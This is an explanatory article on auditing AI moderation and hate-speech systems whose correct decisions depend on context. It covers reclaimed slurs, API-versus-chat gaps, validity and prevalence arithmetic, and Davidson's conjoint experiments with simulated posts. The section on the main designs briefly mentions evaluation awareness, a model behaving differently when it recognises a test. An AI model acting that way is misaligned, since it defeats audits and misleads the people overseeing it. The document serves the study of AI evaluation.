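# Auditing AI systems whose decisions depend on context: what experiments and field monitoring show about deployed behaviour

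## What an audit measures when the right decision depends on context

In an audit of an AI system, an auditor systematically tests or reviews how the system makes decisions, to judge it against a stated standard. Audits exist for the systems companies use to remove social media posts, rank job applicants, fill feeds and answer questions. Auditing is simplest when every input has one right answer, but often the right answer depends on context. For example, the invented post "The queers have taken over the office kitchen again" is a joke from a gay man who has just had lunch there with his friends, but abuse from a colleague who has spent the month complaining about them. A moderation system that receives only the words must treat the two posts alike, so it will get one of them wrong.

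The joke contains a reclaimed slur, one that members of the group it targets use among themselves without hostile meaning. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) measured how much the speaker's identity affects whether people judge such language harmful. They made 109 templates by removing the slurs from posts by Twitter users with non-binary pronouns in their profiles, then filled each template with a series of other slurs. Transgender and non-binary annotators judged 15.5% of the resulting posts harmful when they assumed the author belonged to the group the slur names, and 82.4% when they assumed the author was an outsider.

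The five classifiers and language models in that study did badly on the insiders' posts. When a model flagged one as harmful, the annotators agreed at most 40% of the time, and the model that reached 40% had been told the author's group explicitly and given worked examples. Those models are now several generations old, but their age doesn't affect the gap between 15.5% and 82.4%, which comes from human judgements about who may say what. A more capable model that sees only the text still lacks the fact those judgements depend on, which is the author's group.

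An accuracy score on isolated text therefore partly measures how well a classifier matches the test-maker's guess about who was speaking. A classifier that flags nearly every slur scores badly if the test-maker assumed the speakers belonged to the group the slur targets, and quite well if the test-maker assumed they didn't. Supplying the missing information about the speaker is difficult. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes a hate speech detector that was also given a trained model's guess, based on the tweet and the user's profile, about whether the author belonged to the LGBTQ+ community. On Italian and Spanish tweets, it did about as well as a strong detector without that signal.

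Auditors call the input they give a system a stimulus. It may be a post, a résumé or a conversation. When the right answer depends on context, the stimulus must also include that context, such as the author's profile, the message it replies to and the community where it appears. Auditors usually want to learn about deployed behaviour, meaning what the whole system, including its settings, human reviewers and users, does in real use.

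*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines an audit as a systematic and independent process of gathering evidence, evaluating it and reporting the result to the people concerned. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition for the most capable systems, requiring outside experts with deep, secure access to a company's non-public information. Much research on context-dependent decisions meets only the looser definition, since academics outside the company send inputs to a system and record its outputs.

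### The model, the product and the whole system

Audits often fail to distinguish between the model, the configured product and the whole system. The model turns an input into a score or an answer. The configured product adds hidden instructions, filters, thresholds, memory and other settings. The whole system also includes the moderators who review what the software flags and the users who report posts and appeal against removals.

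Researchers mostly test chatbot models through an API, the programming interface that developers use, while the public uses the finished product in a chat window. To measure the difference, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts both ways to seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families. Across nine benchmarks, the API answers were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average, and repeated runs agreed 2.1 points more often. The interface could also change which model ranked higher. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the chat window (90.8% to 93.9%).

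Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the chat product by adding circulated copies of the companies' hidden instructions. The average absolute gap barely changed, going from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changes to sampling and reasoning settings did not explain the gap either. The companies do not disclose exactly which model version answers in the chat window, so part of the gap may come from a different model, but whatever the cause, an auditor's API score does not describe the chat product.

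Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, put sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT and found that moderation also differed systematically between the API and the web interface. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, point out that companies update models silently, so even a named model's behaviour can change over time through either route. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to state the conditions under which they hold.

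Auditing the whole system can reveal faults that testing the product alone would miss. In January 2025 an Instagram user in Argentina posted a political poem across eight images. The second image contained two slurs, which the poem used in criticising the government and public indifference. Meta's software detected that image and sent it to a moderator, who could not see the other seven. The moderator removed it, the user got a strike, and a second reviewer upheld the decision on appeal. Meta restored the image after the case reached the Oversight Board, a body Meta created to review its moderation decisions. The board's *Reclaimed Slurs Removal Shows Errors in Instagram Carousel Moderation* describes a correct decision as virtually impossible for a reviewer who saw only one image. A test of the detection software would not have found this fault, because it was in the screen Meta gave its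 moderators.

Users' appeals and reports also change outcomes. In November 2021 an account that discusses queer narratives in Arabic culture posted pictures of derogatory Arabic words to explain them. According to the Oversight Board, Meta removed the post, restored it when the user appealed, removed it again after another user reported it, and restored it again after an internal review. The post itself didn't change, so an auditor who checked it once could have recorded it as either removed or allowed.

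Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole by one of its parts. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, explain why testing every part separately does not solve the problem. In their example, an employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed" into a company's mental health chatbot. One component fetches the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another classifies the case as a crisis, and a third writes a suitable crisis response. The company then receives a formal report about ordinary stress, because the error builds up as each component passes its output to the next. Mökander and colleagues therefore want separate audits of the company's procedures, the model and the finished application, with each audit's findings used in the others.

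### The main designs

In a controlled experiment on a model, the auditor sets the inputs, varies chosen features, and holds everything else fixed or randomises it. The method descends from correspondence studies of discrimination. In England in 1969, the social scientists Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke tested employers with matched written applications under Anglo-Saxon, West Indian and Indian names, such as John Robinson, Errol Gardiner and Santokh Singh. *Correspondence Tests* describes how researchers regularly swap the letters between the names, so that no candidate always has the better-written one. To test moderation in the same way, an auditor can submit one post under two author profiles. Auditors can also hold the posts fixed and vary the system. *Model-Dependent Moderation*, by Fasching and Lelkes, compared seven moderation models this way and found that the choice of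 model largely determined the outcome. A conjoint experiment randomises many features of a post at once. Of the four designs, controlled experiments on a model are the best at isolating causes inside it, but they leave out the product and the people around it, and the inputs are only as realistic as the auditor makes them. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently.

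An auditor can instead send controlled inputs to a live system the same way its users do, sometimes from automated accounts (scripts that imitate users). The inputs then pass through the system's real filters and settings. The auditor still chooses the inputs but no longer knows which component produced the result, and cannot stop the company from changing the system during the test.

Randomised experiments assign real users at random to different versions of a product. A platform might show half its users a warning before they post a flagged word, then compare how many posts it removes from each half. Random assignment matters because groups of users already differ in many ways. The National Academies' *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) explains that discrimination may produce part of a racial disparity in outcomes, while personal choice and other factors produce the rest, and that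 separating them takes a study design that supports causal conclusions. Randomised experiments on real users show how people respond to a system, which tests with invented inputs cannot do, but they need willing users and usually a willing platform.

Field monitoring means observing the decisions a system makes in real use. The auditor may read the company's logs, count successful appeals, or draw a random sample of decisions and have people check them. This design comes closest of the four to deployed behaviour, but it gives weak evidence about causes because the auditor doesn't vary anything. If a platform removes more posts from drag performers than from gardeners, the auditor cannot tell from the records alone how much of the difference is due to who the posters are and how much to what they write.

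*Auditing Algorithms*, a conference paper by Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), proposed adapting the discrimination audit to search engines, feeds and recommendations. It distinguishes five designs for auditing internet platforms, and later researchers build on this classification.

| Design | What the researcher does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the algorithm itself | Behaviour depends on the data as well as the code, and companies keep the code secret |
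| Noninvasive user audit | Asks users what they saw, or collects it with their consent | No random assignment; memory is unreliable; a diverse sample is costly |
| Scraping audit | Sends repeated automated queries and stores the results | Queries do not resemble a user's; legal risk; no random assignment |
| Sock puppet audit | Runs automated accounts with chosen characteristics | False data enters the platform; legal risk |
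| Crowdsourced audit | Recruits people to act as testers | Cost |

In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues thought crowdsourced audits were the most promising kind, largely because they read American computer-access law as putting researchers at legal risk if they used scripts, but not if they paid people to do the same thing. They also noted that the purpose of audits had changed. The housing audits of the 1970s estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, so no single landlord mattered much. An audit of a search engine with most of the market examines that one company, which has a strong incentive to resist.

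Bodo, Helberger and colleagues (2017), in *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis*, describe a trade-off between studying simulated users and real ones. Without a comparison with real people, researchers cannot know whether an effect found on scripted profiles occurs outside them. Real people have real histories, but studying them gives researchers less control, costs more and raises privacy problems.

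### Three kinds of validity

Internal validity is how far a study shows that the feature it varied caused the difference in decisions. Dorn and colleagues recount an earlier finding that a toxicity classifier gave tweets by contestants on *RuPaul's Drag Race*, a television competition for drag queens, higher toxicity scores than tweets by white nationalists. The two groups write about different things in different styles, so the finding cannot show which difference caused the gap in scores. Templates avoid this problem. When only the slur in a sentence changes, any systematic change in the score must come from the slur. In the experiment by Dorn and colleagues, the choice of slur affected the language models' harm scores far more than the annotators' ratings, accounting for at least 19% of the variation in the models' scores under the plainest instructions and no more than 5% of the variation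 in the annotators' ratings.

External validity is how far a result holds for other inputs, settings and times. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew random samples of tweets from a single day in September 2022, 20,000 for each of eight languages and four countries, and had three annotators label each tweet. They scored hate speech detectors by average precision, which is high when a detector ranks hateful posts above other posts. The best score was 42.9% on tweets from India and 9.1% on tweets from Kenya, although English is the main language of Twitter in both countries. An auditor who had tested only on Indian tweets would have greatly overestimated how well detection works in Kenya.

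Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the thing it is named for. The annotators in *HateDay* separated hate speech, which attacks people for belonging to a group, from language that is merely offensive, such as swearing or a personal insult. Offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones everywhere, by 2.5 to 1 in French and 19 to 1 in Portuguese. On average, they made up 32.3% of the 50 tweets that the best detector ranked as most hateful. An auditor who labelled both kinds "toxic" would count these offensive tweets as correct detections, so a result reported as hate speech detection would mostly measure the detection of offensive language.

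### Effects and prevalence

An audit can establish whether a feature changes the decision and still give a very poor estimate of how often an error occurs in use.

Suppose that a model wrongly removes 40% of harmless posts that contain a reclaimed slur and 2% of other harmless posts. The effect of the slur is the difference, 38 percentage points. Even if the model and this effect stay the same, the overall share of harmless posts removed depends on how many contain the slur. The model removes 21% of harmless posts in an auditor's test where half contain it, 2.04% on a platform where 1 in 1,000 do, and 5.8% on a platform where 1 in 10 do.

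Only the mixture differs. If *w* is the share of harmless posts that contain the word, *a* the error rate on those posts and *b* the error rate on the rest, the overall error rate is a weighted average:

overall rate = *w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *b*

When *w* is one half, the formula gives 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 2% = 21%. When *w* is 1 in 10, it gives 4% + 1.8% = 5.8%, and when *w* is 1 in 1,000, it gives 0.04% + 1.998%, or about 2.04%. The formula can also be written as *b* + *w* × (*a* − *b*), which shows that the word's effect, *a* − *b*, adds to the overall rate in proportion to how common the word is. A balanced test is a sensible way to estimate *a* and *b* because it collects plenty of both kinds of post, but its 21% is the overall rate only for a platform where half of the harmless posts contain the word.

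The low overall figure can also mislead. Out of a million harmless posts on the first platform, the model wrongly removes 400 of the 1,000 that contain the slur and 19,980 of the other 999,000. Posts with the slur make up about 2% of these mistakes, so a manager who looks only at the total may never notice that the people who write such posts lose two in five of them. On the second platform, posts with the slur account for 40,000 of the 58,000 mistakes, more than two-thirds.

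The formula also requires *a* and *b* to be the rates of the whole system on real posts, whereas an experiment on a model measures the model's rates on the auditor's posts. If moderators on the second platform restored half of the wrongly removed posts with the slur and none of the others, *a* would fall to 20% and the overall rate to 3.8%. But reviewers can also miss errors, as two of them did with the Argentine poem.

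The rarity of hateful posts also raises the share of removals that are mistakes. Suppose the model on the first platform also catches 90% of hateful posts. If half of all posts were hateful, about 98% of its removals would be correct. In *HateDay*, the average share of hateful tweets was 0.7%. At that level, only about 24% of removals would be correct, because almost all posts would be harmless and the model would remove a small percentage of them by mistake.

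This arithmetic explains part of the best-known result from Tonneau and colleagues. The detectors they tested, which date from 2024 or earlier, averaged 87.2% on purpose-built functional tests, 40% on academic collections of hate speech and 9.4% on random tweets. Any imperfect detector would score lower as hate becomes rarer, which explains some of that fall and some of the gap in scores between India, where 1.7% of tweets were hateful, and Kenya, where 0.2% were. The rest reflects a real failing, because the detectors mistook offence for hate and academic collections emphasise different target groups from those most often attacked in hateful tweets.

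Individual cases cannot supply the missing rates. The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) covers five posts that Meta wrongly removed and later restored. In one, an Ecuadorian affectionately greeted a friend as "my cholo", a word that has historically been used to insult indigenous and mestizo people. The posts came to light because the users who wrote them appealed and the Board selected their cases, so they show that the error happens but not how often. In 2024 the Board had asked Meta to publish its internal audits of how accurately its reviewers and software enforce the hate speech rules, in a form that allowed comparison across languages. Meta has since launched a new system for measuring enforcement precision, but by June 2026 it had not shared the data.

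## Simulated posts shown to multimodal models

An auditor without access to a platform's records can use simulated posts to test whether a model treats the same word differently under a Black woman's name and a white man's. These are social media posts that researchers make for a study, with invented text, authors and engagement figures. In *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* (2025), the sociologist Thomas Davidson showed such posts to multimodal models, which read images as well as text, to test whether they judge hate speech in context as people do. In a follow-up, *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (2026), he gave the same posts to models that reason at length before they answer.

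### How Davidson made the posts

Davidson started from 50 short texts, ten each on sports, politics, entertainment, the workplace and everyday life. GPT-4 drafted them, and he edited some by hand. Each text has a gap for an insult. In one, somebody complains about an overhyped film and asks, "Who funds these ___ directors?" The texts mention no specific person, organisation or event, because every insult had to fit every text.

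The gap has seven versions. Five are words tied to an identity: the n-word, a homophobic slur, "bitch", "cracker" (an insult for white people) and the n-word respelled with a final *a*, which represents reclaimed slurs in the experiment. The sixth is "asshole", which refers to no particular group, and the seventh leaves the gap empty. Half of the posts also contain "fucking", whatever is in the gap, so the effect of swearing can be measured separately from the effect of the insult.

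Each post then gets one of 50 authors, ten each for Black women, Black men, white women, white men and anonymous accounts. A named author has a first name that people in an earlier survey strongly associated with the author's race and gender, a username built from that name, such as @logan_77, and a face generated by an image model. Davidson matched names and faces by race and gender because randomising them separately would often have put a name typical of white men beside a Black woman's face. The drawback is that a difference in results between Black and white authors could come from the name, the face or both.

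Finally, a post may have no reply, one that agrees with it, or one that disagrees, and the post shows either a few likes or a few dozen. The replies come from anonymous accounts and discuss the topic, so even hostile ones never object to the slur. Multiplying the options gives 7 × 2 × 50 × 50 × 3 × 2 = 210,000 posts, each saved as an image that looks like a screenshot from X.

| Feature | Values | Number of values | Posts so far |
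|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | None, generic, sexist, homophobic, racist, reclaimed, anti-white | 7 | 7 |
| Swearing | With, without | 2 | 14 |
| Text | Ten templates on each of five topics | 50 | 700 |
| Author | Ten profiles for each of five identities | 50 | 35,000 |
| Reply | None, agrees, disagrees | 3 | 105,000 |
| Likes | 0–5, 25–50 | 2 | 210,000 |

One of the 210,000 simulated posts is the film complaint with "bitch" in the gap and no added swearing. Its author is a Black woman called Tyra, and it has a reply that agrees and a few dozen likes. Another post is identical except that its author is a white man called Scott.

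### The choice between two posts

In May and June 2024, 1,854 American adults each looked at 15 random pairs of posts, or 27,810 pairs in total. They first read X's short policy on hateful conduct, which bans attacks on people because of their race, sexual orientation, gender and similar characteristics. For each pair, they made a forced choice of the post more likely to violate the policy, with no option to answer "both" or "neither". Davidson recruited the participants through Prolific, an online panel, using quotas based on the US census but adding extra Black and LGBT+ participants because hate speech often targets those groups. The models later judged the same pairs under the same policy.

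The corpus allows about 22 billion different pairs, and participants saw at most 55,620 of its 210,000 posts. This sample is large enough because the analysis compares large groups of posts rather than individual ones. The reclaimed slur appeared in roughly 7,900 of the posts shown, about 3,200 of them under Black authors and as many under white authors. Davidson assigned every feature at random, so those two groups are alike on average in everything except the author.

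### The average marginal component effect

Two posts in a pair usually differ in several ways, so a single choice doesn't reveal what drove it. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, proposed a measure that has become standard for such experiments, the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. In simplified notation:

AMCE = Σ [ P(chosen | *t*₁, *r*, *o*) − P(chosen | *t*₀, *r*, *o*) ] × *p*(*r*, *o*)

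The two values being compared are *t*₁ and *t*₀, for example swearing and no swearing. The rest of the post is *r*, and *o* is the other post in the pair. The bracket gives the change in the probability of choosing the post when swearing is added and everything else on the screen stays the same. The sum (Σ) runs over every combination of *r* and *o*, and *p*(*r*, *o*) weights each by how often it occurs.

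Nobody can observe the bracketed difference for one person, because that person cannot see two versions of the same pair for the first time. But with random assignment, we can estimate the average difference by subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's. If participants chose 60% of the posts with swearing and 40% of those without, the estimated AMCE of swearing would be 20 percentage points.

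The AMCE depends on the weights. Suppose that swearing raises a post's chance of selection by 30 points when both posts have the same kind of insult, and by 2 points otherwise. In Davidson's corpus the seven kinds (counting "none") are equally common, so one random pair in seven matches, and the AMCE is 30 × 1/7 + 2 × 6/7 = 6 points. On a platform where 90% of posts had no insult and the rest were split equally among the other six kinds, 81% of random pairs would match and the AMCE would be about 25 points, even though the judge had not changed. Hainmueller and colleagues note that researchers can choose the weights, and could use real-world frequencies as long as the experiment covered the relevant combinations.

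An average can also hide whether a model's decisions depend on who is speaking. The reclaimed slur might add 20 points in one model whoever the author is, while in another it adds nothing for Black authors, 40 points for white authors and 20 for anonymous ones. The AMCE of the slur is 20 points for both models, but only the second model's decisions depend on the author. To tell the models apart, an auditor has to estimate the slur's effect separately for each group of authors and compare the results. Researchers call a difference between these estimates an interaction effect.

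The method also assumes that the order of the two posts makes no difference. This appeared to be false for two of the six models in the 2026 study. Participants chose the first post 49% of the time, but Google's Gemma 4 chose it 61% of the time and Moonshot AI's Kimi-VL 66%. Random ordering prevents this habit from favouring any particular kind of post, but the habit still makes every effect look smaller. If Kimi-VL automatically took the first post in 32% of pairs and judged the others on their content, it would choose the first post 66% of the time, and its AMCEs would be 32% too small. A small model could therefore seem insensitive to context partly because it often chooses by position instead of content. Showing each pair in both orders would reveal how much of the apparent insensitivity comes from position.

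### How closely the models matched people

Davidson found that the larger and more advanced models could use context in ways that closely matched the participants' judgements. Biases tied to the post author's demographics and to particular words were still pervasive, especially in smaller models. Reclaimed slurs are the clearest case where sensitivity to context is useful. *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, an earlier paper on GPT-4o, found that the model's decisions matched human judgements particularly well on who may use such words.

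In one reasoning trace from the 2026 study, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two posts that contained the same racial slur, one by a white woman called Sarah about studio executives and one by Tyra about a basketball play. It chose Sarah's post. In its summary of its reasoning, the model called hers a clear violation because she was an outsider using the word against people, and said Tyra's might be reclaimed slang. The trace is suggestive, but the two posts also differed in tone and topic, so only the comparison across thousands of randomised posts can show whether the author's race decided the matter.

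Whether a model should respond to the author's identity depends on the case. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) studied how markers of a speaker's linguistic identity change language models' hate speech classifications, and found that larger models' verdicts flipped less often. In Davidson's experiments, the larger models did well partly because they responded to the speaker. Both results could hold if larger models are better at telling when identity changes what a word means, but neither establishes that. An auditor who counted every flip as an error would penalize a model for treating Sarah and Tyra differently, even if the difference was appropriate.

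Davidson could use prompts to make models more sensitive to context, but not to eliminate that sensitivity. A platform that wants to hold every author to the same rule therefore can't rely on telling the model to ignore who posted. Some models also responded especially strongly to visual cues of identity, and GPT-4o gave more nuanced evaluations when given a picture and text together than when given either alone. A text-only audit of these models would miss part of how they decide.

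Comparing models with people also has a weakness, because people can be prejudiced. If participants judged ordinary posts more harshly when the author was Black, a model that did the same would score well. A model could also follow X's policy exactly and still disagree with participants about reclaimed slurs, because the policy lists the groups it protects from attack but doesn't mention the author's identity. And a general sample of Americans may judge a word differently from the people who use it. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) compared nine systems with community members' judgements of reclaimed and derogatory uses of three slurs. None of the systems agreed reliably with the community members, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities.

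Davidson's evidence about reclaimed language is even narrower because it is based on one word. The profiles signal race and gender but not sexual orientation, so the experiment cannot test whether a model would accept the homophobic slur from a gay man.

### Where the models reasoned longest

The 2026 study used six models that write out a chain of thought before answering: OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and three smaller models with downloadable weights. Davidson tested whether the models use more effort on the choices that people find difficult. He measured the participants' effort by the time before their first click and the models' by the length of the chain of thought in tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Removing very fast and very slow answers left 27,071 pairs.

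He expected pairs with similar insults to be harder. If one post contains the n-word and the other no insult, a participant can decide at a glance, but if both contain the same word, the choice has to rest on something else. When the insult was the same in both posts, people took 31% longer, and the models' chains of thought were 51% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 306% (Alibaba's Qwen 3.5) longer. Replies and likes also came up more often in Gemini's reasoning summaries when the insults matched, based on a sample of 200 summaries.

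On individual pairs, human time and model effort were only weakly related, with correlations of 0.15 to 0.19. People speed up with practice, get distracted and read at different rates. All the features Davidson varied explained only 6.6% of the variation in their times, even after he adjusted for practice and for differences between people. When he averaged the pairs within each of the 28 possible combinations of insults, the correlations rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. With randomly formed groups, they stayed near 0.15 to 0.19 on average, so averaging alone did not produce the rise. The same kinds of comparison thus tend to take people longer and models more reasoning, but the length of one chain of thought poorly predicts how long one person would need.

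The study also reports how often each model made the same choice as the participant who had judged the pair. Overall agreement ranged from 68.5% for Kimi-VL to 80.8% for Gemini, where chance would give about 50%. Agreement was 84–97% when the insults differed most in offensiveness and 49–60% when they were the same. The low agreement matters for an audit of context because posts with matching insults differ only in author, topic, replies, likes and swearing. A model can resemble people on average but poorly predict what a given person would choose in such a pair.

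That low agreement doesn't show that the models chose badly, because only one participant judged each pair and we don't know how often two people would have agreed. Having several people judge some of the same pairs would give a rate of human agreement to compare with the models' results.

Slightly different instructions further complicate the comparison. Participants picked the post more likely to violate the policy, while the models picked the one that moderators should review first. Faced with two posts that used the n-word, Gemini judged both to be severe violations and chose the one with 26 likes and a supportive reply over the one with 2 likes, reasoning that it could do more harm. A post's reach is a sensible reason to review it sooner but has no bearing on whether it breaks the rule.

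### The case for simulated posts

This design isolates causes, which the comparison of drag performers with white nationalists could not do. Every author identity appears equally often with every text, insult, reply and number of likes, so if a model picks posts by Black men more often than posts by white men, beyond what chance would produce, it must be reacting to the profile.

The corpus also covers combinations that an auditor might not find on a real platform. For example, it has hundreds of posts in which an anonymous account uses the reclaimed slur in a complaint about a colleague and gets a reply that disagrees. Such posts may be very rare on X, and a random sample of tweets could easily contain none. With the corpus, an auditor can study the interaction between slur and author without first collecting millions of posts and guessing each writer's race.

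The experiment also avoids exposing real users, because the posts and faces are artificial. No real person's post enters a dataset, and no one loses an account because of a test. Participants did read offensive material, but they had agreed to this beforehand. Afterwards they learned that the posts were artificial and received details of support services.

The stimuli are also reusable. Davidson collected the human answers in 2024 and could compare new models with them two years later. Running all the pairs through each of the three commercial reasoning models cost between $350 and $700. Those models are already old by industry standards, but an auditor could run the same test on their successors for a modest sum. Repeating a test is much harder on a platform whose users and rules keep changing.

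### What a forced choice leaves out

Forced choices suit elections, where a voter has to pick one candidate, and queues for human review, where moderators with limited time need to know which post to look at first. They suit removal decisions less well, because a platform can take down both posts in a pair or neither.

A moderator who followed the crude rule of removing any post with one of the five identity-based words would remove exactly one post in 41% of Davidson's random pairs, both in 51%, and neither in 8%. A forced choice produces the same kind of record in all three cases, with one post chosen and the other not. When Gemini compared two sports posts that called people "assholes", it concluded that neither violated the policy. It then looked for a difference between them, considered the posters' names and the targets of the insults, and chose the post with more likes. The data include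 that choice but omit Gemini's conclusion that both posts were acceptable.

Two models can even make the same choice in every possible pair, and so have identical AMCEs, yet moderate very differently. For example, both could rank the 210,000 posts in the same order, from most to least offensive, but one could remove the top 1% (2,100 posts) and the other the top 30% (63,000 posts). Each kind of insult appears in 30,000 posts. If the insult alone determined the order, as it nearly does for most of these models when two insults differ greatly, the lenient model would leave up 93% of the posts with the n-word. The strict model would remove all of them, all the posts with the homophobic slur, and 3,000 with the reclaimed slur, which comes next in Davidson's ranking of offensiveness.

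The same problem affects measurements of bias. Suppose a model gives posts with the reclaimed slur a score of 0.6 when the author is white and 0.4 when the author is Black, all else being equal. In a forced choice between the two, it always picks the white author's post. With a removal threshold of 0.7, both posts stay up. At 0.5, only the white author's post comes down. At 0.3, both come down, including the Black author's, which people may regard as ordinary. The forced choice gives the same result at all three thresholds, but the difference in removal rates is zero at 0.7, 100 percentage points at 0.5, and zero at 0.3.

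Real moderation systems differ widely in how severely they score the same text. Fasching and Lelkes gave 958,500 synthetic hateful sentences to seven systems, which scored each one between 0 and 1. Average scores ranged from 0.514 for Google's Perspective API to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation tool. For sentences attacking "woke people", the averages ranged from 0.417 to 0.943. A platform that swapped one tool for another and kept its threshold could therefore remove far more or far fewer posts. The averages are not removal rates, because each company defines its scores differently and a platform can set its own threshold, but they show that a model's overall severity needs to be measured separately. Outsiders usually lack this measurement because Facebook, Instagram and X do not make clear which models they use, as Fasching notes in the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are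 inconsistent detecting hate speech*.

Forcing a choice can also create difficulty that would not exist in practice. People took longest on pairs with no insults or only mild ones. They spent 69% more time when neither post had an insult than when one contained the n-word and the other had no insult, and Qwen 3.5 wrote about eleven times as many tokens. A moderator looking at either harmless post alone could approve it at once. Davidson suggests that platforms could use the length of a model's reasoning to pick out hard cases for human review. His results support that for comparisons, but a platform would usually judge posts one at a time, so an auditor would have to test separately whether longer reasoning also indicates harder cases in that setting.

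A forced choice may also make small differences look large. If a model scores two posts 0.50 and 0.51, it must still pick one, so a feature that barely affects the score can decide every close pair. In *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, participants instead rated how hateful each post was and said what should happen to it, such as deleting the post or banning its author. Their judgements depended heavily on what the post said and only a little on its context. Participants could give two equally bad posts the same rating, which may explain why context counted for less than in Davidson's study, but the two studies also differed in the countries they covered and the features of their posts.

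An auditor can ask a model both to choose between posts and to judge each one separately. Hainmueller and colleagues had respondents choose between two candidates and then rate each one from one to seven. *Changing the lens* (Treger, 2025) observes that many conjoint studies still use or report only the forced choice. For a moderation audit, the simplest addition would be a yes-or-no question about whether each post violates the policy. The answers would distinguish the lenient model from the strict one and show how often each removes the reclaimed slur when the author is Black and when the author is white.

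## How far simulated posts can stand in for real ones

A yes-or-no question would improve Davidson's experiment, but the answers would still concern invented posts. Results from such posts might not carry over to a platform, for four reasons. The language may differ from what people write. The posts may lack context that affects decisions on the platform. Slurs and other features may occur far more often than in real posts. And the human judgements used as a benchmark may come from the wrong people, or may not match how those people act.

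### Telling generated posts from real ones

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, tested how well language models imitate users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. Nine models with downloadable weights wrote one-sentence replies to real posts in the style of particular users. In the standard method, the model received a description of the user that GPT-4o had written from the user's earlier replies. The researchers then trained a classifier on equal numbers of real and generated replies and tested it on new ones. It classified at least 85% correctly for every model on every platform, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

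The researchers then tried to make the replies harder to detect. Describing the user had hardly helped, but showing the model ten of the user's real replies cut the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant earlier posts cut it by another 2 to 10. They also had each model write 20 replies to the same post and kept the one that a second classifier rated most human. After these changes, the original type of classifier was still right 70–80% of the time. The models imitated hashtags and emojis better than before, but differences in toxicity and emotion persisted.

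The replies that were hardest to detect as simulated were also less similar in meaning to what the real user had written. An auditor who keeps the most human-looking version of each post may therefore change its meaning, which is a problem in an experiment that has to hold meaning fixed.

Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026), in *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, compared real and generated replies to English and German political posts from X. They gave the model Qwen3 8B three of a user's earlier exchanges and asked for the next reply, using both the ordinary release and a version fine-tuned on 5,000 real examples. A classifier then sorted the replies into human, ordinary and fine-tuned. The researchers measured its performance by F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most texts of a kind and rarely applies the label wrongly. With the best set of features, it scored 0.83 in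 German and 0.80 in English on the ordinary model's replies, and 0.69 and 0.64 on the fine-tuned model's. The ordinary model wrote more complex sentences than people did and expressed positive emotion more often. A classifier that used only word frequencies identified the ordinary model's replies almost as well, scoring 0.83 and 0.78.

People can sometimes spot generated text too. Casula and colleagues reported in 2024 that annotators identified synthetic hate speech texts with 87–92% accuracy. But in *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) found that people did much worse with Reddit discussions. The researchers took real threads on subjects such as food, health and sport, and had GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B replace every comment with a new one of about the same length. The 203 participants saw the real and generated threads side by side, with the same usernames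 and pattern of replies, and tried to pick the human one. They were right 61% of the time overall, 66% when the generated thread was by GPT-4o and 56% when it was by Llama 3.

A classifier can detect most generated posts even though people can barely tell them from real ones, because it can combine many weak clues. Suppose that 30% of real posts contain a typo and only 10% of generated ones do. A reader who calls every post with a typo human, and every other post generated, will be right 60% of the time if both kinds are equally common. If there are nine more clues of the same strength, all independent, a classifier that calls a post human when it has at least two of the ten will be right 79% of the time. Pagan and colleagues' classifier had thousands of labelled examples to learn such patterns from, whereas each participant in the Reddit study judged only six pairs.

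The participants who did best in that study noticed some of the differences that the classifiers detected. About half of them said the generated comments were too formal or polished, and about a fifth mentioned the lack of typos and slang. A similar share said the generated users agreed with each other too much.

The subject of the text probably also matters, because companies train chat models to be polite, which is less of a handicap when imitating a thread about food than a hateful post. Consistent with this, Pagan and colleagues found that models without assistant training were generally harder to detect. The larger version of Llama 3.1 was no harder to detect than the smaller one. All of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so an auditor who generates posts with a newer model would have to measure its realism again.

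Each text in Davidson's posts had to suit every insult, so an extremely offensive word often appears in a tidy and fairly mild sentence. A real post with the same word may contain other signs of hostility or affection, such as a threat or a private joke. A model that relies on those signs has fewer of them to use in the experiment and may give the author's name and face more weight than it would on X.

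### What a single post leaves out

A simulated post can read exactly like a real one and still lack the information needed to judge it. Better wording would not show whether the author of the office kitchen joke is a friend or a hostile colleague. The verdict can also depend on community norms. Members of a forum for drag performers may trade elaborate insults for entertainment, while the same insults would be startling on a forum for new parents. Davidson's posts show no community and at most one reply, which never reacts to the insult. A reply of "lol, love you too" from the person insulted would be good evidence that the word was friendly, and a model that ignored every reply in the experiment might still respond strongly to that one.

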